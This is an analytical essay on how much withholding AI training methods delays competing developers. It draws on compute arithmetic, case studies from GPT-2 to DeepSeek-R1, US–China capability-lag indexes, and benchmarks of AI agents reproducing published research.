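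If a method behaves like the transformer, publishing it can leave a follower further behind in effective compute than before. Suppose the method makes a leader with ten times the follower's compute ten times as efficient. At the rate above, it makes the follower about 3.8 times as efficient, so the gap grows from 10-fold to 26-fold. If the leader keeps the method secret, the gap grows to 100-fold. The follower still wants the method, but gains about 12 months from it instead of 20.

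Methods that depend on scale are also harder to rediscover with few chips, because a small experiment may show little benefit, or even harm, from a method that works very well on a large cluster. Josephson's team found this pattern with multi-query attention, a technique that saves memory. Its inventor tested it in 2019 on small models, for which memory was not a serious problem, and it became valuable when models grew. A follower might try such a method, see no improvement and drop it. If the leader publishes, the follower knows the method is worth trying again with more chips. So a follower short of compute gains less from methods that depend on scale, but the leader may also be able to keep them secret longer.

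This argument relies on extrapolating from LSTM experiments that stopped below 10^17 operations, about five orders of magnitude short of the scale that matters. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two large changes still explain most of the gain if the difference between the slopes is 25% larger or smaller, but the slopes might change at large scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of published models, found little sign that methods had changed the slopes. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the value of extra compute over the shorter period they studied.

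Small developers have also gained more since then than the experiments might suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the cost of matching GPT-2, a small model by current standards, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. A follower with very few chips could use these gains.

### What experiments cost

A follower without the method also uses compute looking for it. Denain and Wu estimated how companies divide their research compute, using documents that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) published when they sold shares in January 2026. They converted the operations in each company's final training runs into dollars and compared the result with its total spending on research compute.

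| Company | Research compute, about a year | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu AI | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments, on generating training data and on models that the companies never released. This gives a rough upper limit on what knowing every method in advance could save. If Zhipu had needed only final runs, it could have spent eight times as much on them, and MiniMax more than four times as much. If compute grows fourfold a year, those savings equal about 18 and 13 months of growth. No paper would save that much, because a developer would still have to generate data and adapt the methods to its own machines.

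If followers successfully copy the leader's methods, final training runs should take a larger share of their budget than of the leader's. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Zhipu doesn't. MiniMax's result depends on an uncertain estimate for its video models, and without those models the share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu think three companies with wide margins of error are not enough to settle the question. Zhipu may be failing to learn what the leaders know, or it may know and still need experiments to make the methods work.

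Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In an April essay, Epoch AI considers whether such companies could compensate by inventing better methods. Scarcity gives them a reason to try risky ideas that could save compute, while a leader may stick to a proven recipe because a failed run costs it much more. DeepSeek, for example, invented several efficient techniques. But leaders can run more experiments, hire more of the best researchers and copy whatever followers publish. Epoch AI notes that scaling laws, reasoning models and large language models based on the transformer all came from OpenAI or Google. It concludes that followers probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage, though it doesn't rule this out.

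### Large gains for little compute

DeepSeek's V3 suggests that better methods can make up for much of a shortage of computing power. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took eleven times as many, 30.8 million, on somewhat better chips, and V3 was competitive with it. Josephson credits a mixture-of-experts design, a more efficient form of attention and less precise arithmetic. A follower can thus cut the computing power it needs about tenfold on its own, at least relative to a competitor that isn't using the same techniques. Once DeepSeek had published the techniques, Meta and every other leader could use them too.

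Some estimates of overall progress are also much faster than the threefold a year assumed earlier. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with a plausible range from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at models that reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model, and finds that the compute required falls about 60-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match an existing model in about seven months without buying more chips. The 60-fold figure may be too high, because developers tune later models to the tests and some models were trained on the test questions. If progress is that fast, a follower that was actually cut off from new methods would also lose more.

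The strongest evidence that a better method can make up for having fewer chips comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in September 2024. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o, the model o1 probably grew out of, would have needed about nine times as much initial training compute to match o1 on a set of difficult science questions. Across several tests and models, including Anthropic's Claude, the central estimate was around ten times, with a range from one to a hundred. Yet training the models to reason probably took less than 20% more compute.

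By the earlier conversion, a secret method worth a tenfold increase in compute should delay a follower by 20 months if the follower's compute grows fourfold a year. The delay was shorter in this case because other developers released reasoning models within months. But a company that could have kept such a method to itself would have gained more from it than from a year of buying chips. Mertens and colleagues' results for the frontier are little help in judging this possibility, because they come from a period and a sample with few reasoning models.

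Reasoning helped greatly with mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers during training, but did little for creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI estimates that only about half of the gain from reasoning, a factor of roughly three on a multiplicative scale, came from the training. The rest came from letting the model think for longer, which in the Claude models meant writing 10 to 20 times as many tokens. A follower with few chips could therefore match the leader's test scores well before it had enough computing power to offer the same model to millions of users.

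## How long AI followers took when methods were published and when they were not

OpenAI and DeepMind have published the methods behind some of their best-known systems and withheld the methods behind others. If secrecy delays followers a lot, followers should have taken longer to match the systems whose methods stayed secret. The table compares the lag in five cases, measured from the leader's announcement to the first announcement of a roughly comparable system by someone else.

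| System | Disclosed | Withheld | First comparable follower | Lag | What seems to have set the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, February 2019) | Architecture, outline of the training, small version's weights | Training code, data, larger weights (for up to nine months) | OpenGPT-2, from two master's students, August 2019 | 6 months | Obtaining compute, rebuilding the code and data |
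| GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | Architecture and most settings | Weights, training code, full data | Jurassic-1-Jumbo, from AI21 Labs, August 2021 | 14 months | Compute, then engineering skill |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind, November 2020) | Outline of the design | Detailed method, code and weights, until July 2021 | RoseTTAFold, from the University of Washington, July 2021 (less accurate) | 7 months | Working out the method |
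| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | Test results | Nearly everything else | Gemini Ultra, from Google, December 2023 | 9 months | Probably compute and training time |
| o1 (OpenAI, September 2024) | Test results, the general approach, a few samples of reasoning | Detailed method, weights, most of the reasoning | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Working out the method and training the model |

Followers took 6 and 14 months when the leader published its method, and 4, 7 and 9 months when it didn't. On their own, these times give no sign that secrecy slowed anyone, but the systems needed very different amounts of compute, and companies were spending far more money to catch up with OpenAI in 2023 than in 2019.

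### GPT-2 and the student's copy

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. AI researchers normally put their code and models online so that others can check the results, but OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce deceptive text. It published a paper on the design but released the weights in stages, from a small version in February 2019 to the full model in November. Toby Shevlane studied this release for his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, using public sources and 42 interviews with members of the AI research community.

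Shevlane points out that staged release depends on coordination, because OpenAI could hold back only its own copy of the full GPT-2. In May 2019 researchers in Seattle announced Grover, a model of the same size and almost the same design, which they had trained to write and detect fake news. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 using free computing power from Google. He planned to release it but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

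Leahy's copy had the same number of parameters as the original but performed worse. He later warned people who downloaded his code that he had not matched OpenAI's results and had found no bug to explain the difference. He had the published design and enough chips to train a model that size, so he probably lacked either a detail the paper left out or the experience to find his mistake.

In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a better copy. They too were new to language models. They adapted Grover's published code, collected their own data and used about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. Their model did about as well as OpenAI's on several tests. OpenAI's staged release therefore kept a model like GPT-2 from the public for six months rather than nine. Publishing the weights at once would have saved the students the work, but publishing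 only the missing details might have helped Leahy more.

### GPT-3 and the value of published settings

OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture and most of its settings in a 75-page paper, but let outsiders use the model only through its own servers. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, more than a hundred times as many as training GPT-2. Followers took longer to match GPT-3 than they had taken to match GPT-2, even though the GPT-3 paper was more detailed.

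In 2022, AI researcher Ben Cottier studied nine models similar to GPT-3. He recorded what each model's developers had published and estimated how much some of their decisions about what to publish had sped up or slowed down other projects. Two of the projects he looked at most closely were GPT-NeoX-20B, a smaller model from the volunteer group EleutherAI (which Leahy had helped to found), and Meta's OPT-175B.

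| What OpenAI did | Cottier's estimate of the effect | His 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed the settings | Saved 8% of the compute needed to replicate GPT-3 | 1% to 20% |
| Disclosed the settings | Shortened work on GPT-NeoX-20B by 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| Withheld the training code | Lengthened work on GPT-NeoX-20B by 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Withheld the training code | Lengthened work on OPT-175B by 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |

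EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings because it couldn't afford to search for good ones on a model with 20 billion parameters. The 8% saving came to about $440,000, but it saved very little time for a follower whose compute was growing. If compute grows fourfold a year, an 8% saving equals about three weeks of growth, and a 20% saving about two months.

The missing code delayed EleutherAI about four times as long as it delayed Meta. EleutherAI's contributors worked on the model mostly in their spare time, and developed their code from December 2020 until they released the model in February 2022. Cottier thought that a lack of suitable data, and of code to process it, delayed them another four weeks. Together, the two delays came to about three months out of 14. Meta had full-time engineers and code of its own. Hiding code thus delays amateurs more than large companies, which are usually the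 competitors a leader cares about.

Cottier thought these projects were held back mainly by a lack of access to compute, then by a lack of skilled people, and less by publication decisions. He also thought that publishing weights a year or two late did little to help anyone build better models. The first open-weight models comparable to GPT-3 appeared about two years after it, and by then Google and DeepMind had better models. He was 90% confident that training code published this late would speed up a leading developer's next model by no more than a month.

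These are one researcher's estimates. Most are judgements about what would have happened if OpenAI had acted differently, which nobody can observe, and his ranges reflect his own uncertainty rather than measured error. His ranking is plausible for models that scale up a known method, such as GPT-3, which was mostly a bigger GPT-2, but it is weaker evidence about models that depend on a new idea.

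The 14-month lag also partly reflects when companies chose to announce their models. DeepMind trained Gopher, a model larger than GPT-3, in November and December 2020 but didn't reveal it until December 2021. A follower with plenty of chips and experienced engineers had therefore trained a similar model about seven months after GPT-3 was published, half the time public announcements suggest.

### AlphaFold 2 before its paper

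DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 easily won an international contest in predicting protein structures in November 2020. For more than seven months afterward, outsiders had only a high-level description of it. They knew that the program predicted a structure directly from the sequences of related proteins, that it used attention (the transformer's central mechanism), and that one part of it handled positions in space the same way however the protein was turned. Epoch AI notes that they didn't know the specific architecture, the measures of error DeepMind trained it to reduce, or its other training innovations.

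The University of Washington team built RoseTTAFold from this outline. It averaged 80.3% on a measure of how closely a predicted structure matches the real one, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that the team trained it with about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly half of DeepMind's total. The team had less compute as well as less information, so we can't tell how much of the ten-point difference came from each. Both groups published their papers on the same day in July 2021, so we also can't tell how long the Washington team would have needed to close the gap without DeepMind's paper.

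This is the strongest evidence in the table that secrecy matters. Compute was not a severe obstacle and the team was among the most experienced in the world, but it still fell clearly short without the details. An academic project called OpenFold later used the published method to train a program from scratch that matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Its members released the program in 2022, but they had less reason to hurry because DeepMind had already let everyone use the original.

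### GPT-4

OpenAI said almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Google announced Gemini Ultra nine months later and released it in February 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, twelve months after GPT-4. Both companies reported better results than GPT-4's on most of the tests they published. The first Chinese model to surpass GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities appeared in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

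Secrecy may have caused only part of this lag. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3, and few companies had a cluster that could do that in 2023. The broad design also leaked quickly. By July 2023 unconfirmed reports described a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters, and Google had already published papers on that kind of architecture. If the reports were roughly right, rivals learned the outline after four months and still needed another five to eight to announce a match. Secrecy could explain those extra months only if the important methods didn't leak.

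OpenAI withheld its methods from American and Chinese companies alike, yet the Chinese companies took two to five months longer than the American ones. Secrecy alone doesn't explain that difference. Chinese companies had fewer chips, but they were also less likely than Google or Anthropic to hire someone from OpenAI, so less of what OpenAI withheld may have reached them.

By the end of 2024, OpenAI still hadn't published GPT-4's methods, but a good follower hardly needed them because others had found better ones. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.4 × 10^24 operations, a sixth of GPT-4's total, and a version from March 2025 scored 136.5 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 125.8 for the original GPT-4.

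### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

o1 looks like a harder secret to crack, because reasoning models depended on a new way of training and not only on more chips. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning from users, showing them a summary instead, and warned some of those who tried to extract it.

OpenAI's announcement in September 2024 still revealed that the company had taught the model to reason at length using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours whatever led to good ones. A chart showed that scores rose steadily with both more of this training and more time to think. OpenAI also printed several complete examples of the reasoning, in which the model noticed mistakes and started again. Customers paid for the hidden tokens, so they could count how much the model wrote before answering. Researchers could infer what kind of training to try and what success would look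 like, but they couldn't tell how OpenAI had scored the attempts, what problems it had used or which obvious approaches had failed.

DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model in November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Alibaba released one the same month, and Google followed in December. DeepSeek and Moonshot both announced full versions on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning within about two weeks of o1's announcement, although Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so even then Anthropic would have been more than two weeks behind.

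OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December. R1 scored slightly higher than that version on competition mathematics (79.8% against 79.2%) and lower on difficult science questions (71.5% against 75.7%). Epoch AI estimates that R1's total training compute was about 4 × 10^24 operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. A shortage of chips therefore didn't stop DeepSeek from matching most of o1's results within about four months.

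In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning procedure that it later used for R1. It also had a strong base model in V3, and teaching that model to reason took little extra compute. In the earlier model of delay, E was short because DeepSeek had already built nearly everything it needed, so K, the time it took to find the method, mattered. But K was only a few months because so much of the method was public or could be guessed.

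DeepSeek then published the method and the weights. Within days, a Berkeley group used the method to teach a small model to solve an arithmetic game for about $30. Hugging Face started a project to reconstruct the code and data that DeepSeek had left out. The French company Mistral released its first reasoning models in June, using a modified version of DeepSeek's method. According to Epoch AI, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

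R1's publication clearly helped small groups, but its effect on strong competitors is harder to see. xAI and Anthropic released models with similar or better overall scores within five weeks, too soon for the paper to have helped them much. Alibaba's Qwen3 reached R1's level on the index in late April, three months after R1. DeepSeek had taken about a month longer to follow o1, but Alibaba had a reasoning model before R1, so the shorter gap may have nothing to do with openness.

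### Measuring how far China is behind

Case studies depend on which model someone chooses as the match. Epoch AI avoids some of this by tracking the best Chinese and American models day by day on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an essay by a pseudonymous commentator, explains how the index works. Each test has a difficulty and a slope, and a model's expected score on it is roughly

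score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should therefore score 50%, and the slope determines how sharply scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI fits one capability number to all of a model's available results, so it can compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points on this scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

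Epoch AI measures the lag on each day by finding when the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model on that day, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, peaking just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then more than eight months old.

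The lag between open-weight and closed models looks similar to the lag between Chinese and American ones, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI later put the open-weight lag since January 2026 at four months on average, with a gap of eight points. The best models have gained about 15 points a year since 2024, and at that pace eight points would take more than six months. The two estimates of the lag differ because the top score rises in jumps. The day after a leader releases a much better model, its competitors are many points behind, though they may have been level with it the day before.

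A single release can greatly change how far behind a company appears, without a matching change in what the company knows. By one calculation from the same index, Google DeepMind was more than seven months behind the frontier's trend at one point in May 2024 and slightly ahead of it later that month, after releasing a new model.

### Different tests, different lags

scaling01 compared Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, with American models on two indexes, and the result depended heavily on which index was used.

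| Measure | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch AI index |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3's lag behind the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| China's lag from fitted trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

A follower can catch up on a popular test faster than it catches up in general. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave more than half the weight in its index to programming and to tasks in which a model acts as an agent, where Chinese models are strong. Kimi K3 did much worse on Epoch AI's hard mathematics problems, trailing an American model that was seven months old. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of one of Zhipu's models, many companies buy training data for whichever tests they are behind on.

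These figures measure the age of the American models that a Chinese model now equals, not how long China will take to equal today's best. scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, around March 2027, a lag of 11 months with a range of about 9 to 14. The forecast relies on scaling01's estimate of Mythos's score, but it shows that a five-month lag by one definition can be an 11-month lag by another.

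Some measures show almost no gap between the best American and Chinese models, but a small percentage can represent several months of progress. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored only 2% higher than o3, and OpenAI released them almost four months apart. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026 concluded that the difference in performance had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026), because R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025 and Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3% that October.

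A test by the American government fits better with Epoch AI's figures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. CAISI considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release.

### The gap in November 2026

By late November the American lead seemed to be growing. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it had added, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up, so part of the apparent widening since July comes from that change. The same article cites an Epoch AI report that put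 Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, close to the average gap since 2023. Fable 5.2 came out later and probably increased the gap.

The next Chinese flagship models were also running late. Zhipu missed its planned November date for releasing GLM-5.5, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. An unnamed source said American companies' safeguards against distillation had delayed it, and thought a new American rule on renting advanced chips abroad, in force since 19 November, could push the release into 2027. Moonshot rents much of its computing power outside China. A person who knew its operations said that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost that access entirely, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027.

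Less frequent releases would increase the measured lag even if each new model were no further behind on the day it came out. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that is five months behind the frontier and then nothing for six months, while the frontier advances steadily. Its lag grows from five months to 11 before the next release and averages eight. With a year between releases, the lag grows to 17 months and averages 11.

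In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two American measures to affect different stages of training. Safeguards against distillation would have the earlier effect, slowing the updates that companies make by further training an existing model. Limits on rented chips would matter more for the large initial training runs behind new flagships. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected Moonshot and Alibaba to suffer most because they rely more on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on using its chips.

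VOA reports that existing providers could apply for permission to continue their services after 17 February 2027, so the rule had barely begun to have an effect by early December and can't explain much of a delay that had already happened. Zhipu meanwhile released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it perform like models three or four times as large. If that is true, Zhipu is making up for part of its chip shortage with its own methods.

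### Why the lag can't tell us what secrecy does

Epoch AI's series starts too late to show whether the lag grew when American companies stopped publishing. It begins in January 2023, two months before OpenAI published its uninformative report on GPT-4, but the first broad American controls on advanced chips date from October 2022. The series therefore has no earlier period in which Chinese companies could both read the leaders' methods and buy the best chips.

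Several other things changed during the series. The American government tightened its chip controls, while Chinese companies smuggled chips or rented them abroad. Some Chinese developers allegedly began distilling American models on a large scale, and American companies later made this harder. Chinese companies published more of their own methods, which helped their Chinese competitors as well as the Americans. The tests also changed, as older ones became too easy.

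Measuring the lag by release dates adds another error, because American companies often use a new model internally before they sell it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies tend to release their models sooner after finishing them, and guesses that this difference hides about two months of the American lead. If American companies start holding their models back for longer, the measured lag will shrink even if the real one stays the same.

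ChinaTalk also describes the best attempt to separate the causes, by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It estimates that leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad, and that this advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. This roughly matches the earlier arithmetic, in which a follower whose effective compute grows twelvefold a year needs about 13 months to grow sixteenfold. But the observed lag is only about half that, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likewise puts it at six and a half months.

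The institute attributes the difference to distillation, which it estimates saves Chinese companies about 6.5 months. It bases this estimate partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1. ChinaTalk's author suspects that the total benefit of following is somewhat larger, because followers also hear about techniques that work and buy specialised training data more cheaply once it is a few months old. The article estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any of these benefits.

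These estimates seem to leave no delay for secrecy to explain, but that depends on how much followers really gain from distillation and other borrowing. In simplified form,

lag = delay from less compute + delay from secrecy − time saved by borrowing

With a lag of 6.5 months and a delay of 13 months from compute, borrowing must save 6.5 months more than secrecy adds. If borrowing saves 6.5 months, secrecy adds no delay. If it saves 10, secrecy adds 3.5. The lag is the same in both cases, and the evidence on distillation is much too rough to show which is right.

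A better test would compare followers that have similar chips and staff but differ in whether they can read a particular method. No pair of AI models on record fully meets those conditions. Gopher and RoseTTAFold come closest, since both came from expert teams that took about seven months. DeepMind had OpenAI's published method for GPT-3 and built Gopher, a larger model. The University of Washington had only an outline of DeepMind's method for AlphaFold 2, and its RoseTTAFold scored ten points lower than AlphaFold 2.

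## What changes when AI systems do the engineering

AI agents, which are language models that use software tools and work through long tasks, now do a growing share of AI engineering. People who think secrecy matters little usually assume that skilled engineers are scarce. If a follower needs a year to hire engineers and let them learn from failed runs, withholding a paper would barely slow it. But if the follower can get that labour from a model, the lack of a method may be what holds it back.

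### Rebuilding research from a paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could repeat the experiments in 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The agents could not look at the original code, so they had to write their own, along with a script that ran everything. The testers then ran that script on a fresh machine. With help from the papers' authors, the team had broken the work into 8,316 small checks, such as whether the code contained a certain step, whether it ran and whether the results matched. An agent's score was the weighted share of checks it passed.

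The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts. o1 led at first but improved little after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. The agents also received the authors' clarifications of points the papers left vague, which a competitor would not get.

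Scores were higher by 2026, though by less than one might expect. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 33.7% with Zhipu's GLM-5, at about $12 a paper. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 scored 29.5% in the same study. These scores aren't strictly comparable with those from 2025, because a different model did the grading. A simple agent using GLM-5 scored only 22.6%, so much of the improvement came from how Chen and colleagues organised the work. Their agents recorded plans, experiments and failures in shared files, much as Meta's engineers kept a logbook for OPT-175B.

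Agents are much better at writing plausible code than at getting the right results from it. On a version of PaperBench that grades code without running it, o1 scored 43.4% in 2025, and Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) reached 73.7% in *ReproAgent*. They point out that papers leave out software defaults and conventions that specialists take for granted, so their system looks for these details in code released with related papers. That works only if somebody has published related code, so a company that withholds one method hides less if others in the field still publish than if the whole field has stopped.

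### What withholding the code costs an agent

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 papers from a 2025 conference. The agent had to reproduce one central result from each paper. The study grouped the papers by what their authors had released.

| What the authors released | Papers the best agent reproduced |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
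| Data, but no code | 15% |

Agents thus did much worse when they had to write the code from the paper. Papers released without code may also have results that are harder to reproduce, which could explain some of the difference. Each agent tried each paper only once, and none of the four models was among the strongest available. Salunkhe and colleagues mention an earlier effort in which people reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code. Those were different papers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that these agents were much worse at reproducing results than a patient human.

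Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their available computing time, so a shortage of chips did not cause the failures. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. An experienced engineer would know to make those checks.

An older test is better designed for measuring what a disclosed method is worth. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, used a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 as fast as possible, in which people had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three in about a year. An agent starts with the code for one record and tries to match the next, either with no hint or with a description of what changed. Its score is

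share of speed-up recovered = (old time − agent's time) ÷ (old time − next record's time)

If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent gets to 9, it has recovered half the speed-up. The difference between its scores with and without the description measures how much the description helped. In 2025 agents struggled even with detailed descriptions, so disclosure alone was far from enough for them to reproduce the improvements. Those agents used models from the generation of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which later models have far surpassed. Running the same test on current agents would be a cheap way to find out whether published methods have become more useful to them.

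### Research questions without a published answer

Copying a known result is easier than finding one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for chips, and web access. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

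The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to those the original researchers had taken, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and dropped them. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of running better experiments. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

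Two papers are a very small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and stronger models have come out since. For a follower, though, how the agents failed is more informative than the scores. An agent that tries the right idea, tests it badly and discards it would gain a lot from a sentence in a rival's paper saying that the idea works.

### What the companies report about themselves

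The companies' own figures are more impressive. The ones below come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and nobody outside the company has been able to check most of them.

| Anthropic's measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May) |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 1 (2024) | 8 times as much (second quarter) |
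| Speed-up of a small model's training code | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April) |
| Claude's success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% (six months before) | 76% (May) |

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A Claude model judged the success rates in the last row. The training-code test is the most relevant to methods because Claude finds the improvements itself. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

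Anthropic also describes a project in which agents worked almost entirely by themselves to study how far a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks.

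These figures don't show that AI research as a whole has doubled its pace and sustained it. OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none of its new models had reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Epoch AI described the gains from AI-assisted research in April as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, though it expected them to grow within a few years. Its capabilities index has risen fairly steadily since 2024, even as Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to most of it. Anthropic points instead to the length of tasks that models can complete, which it says now doubles every four months rather than every seven. That faster growth could come from AI's help with research, but it could equally come from more compute and better training for long tasks.

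More code can produce only a modest gain because the other parts of the work still take time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code had become the constraint inside the company. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

If writing code takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the team works about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if writing code took no time, the team would work only twice as fast.

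### Three possible outcomes

The table uses the earlier arithmetic for a follower that builds while it searches to compare possible outcomes. The example is invented and assumes that the follower has a published method after one month. The other columns show how long the follower needs to obtain a withheld method and to prepare its staff and equipment.

| Situation | Months to obtain a withheld method | Months to prepare | Delay from secrecy |
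|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineers only | 9 | 12 | None |
| Agents speed up the engineering | 9 | 2 | 7 months |
| Agents also speed up the search | 3 | 2 | 1 month |
| Agents do both, but chips are short | 3 | 18 | None |

Secrecy matters most when AI agents can do the engineering but can't discover the method themselves. A follower can then use a published method almost at once, so a leader that publishes gives away much more than it used to. This requires that agents can get a method working from its description and that the follower already has enough chips. The first condition only partly held in 2026, at least for the models that Salunkhe and colleagues tested. In their test, even the best agent failed on most of the papers that came with code, data and weights. Recent models had nearly mastered an easier test, in which agents rerun released code from papers already known to be reproducible.

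Secrecy would matter less if AI agents were good at finding methods, but the evidence that they are is mixed. *NatureBench* (2026) compared agents' results with the best published in *Nature* and its sister journals, and the strongest agent, Claude Opus 4.7, equalled or beat them on 47.8% of tasks. An agent can match a result without finding the same method, but a follower mostly cares about the result. *ResearchClawBench* (2026), however, found agents far from reliable at rediscovering scientific results from start to finish. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), which asked for better machine-learning methods, the best human methods averaged 42.6 points and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 36.0. Claude was allowed only three tests of its ideas for each task, fewer than a real follower would run.

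AI agents do best when they have a score to improve, as in Anthropic's supervision project. Followers can use a leader's product to get such a score, which should help agents rediscover methods testable on small models. It should help less with methods whose benefits appear only at large scale.

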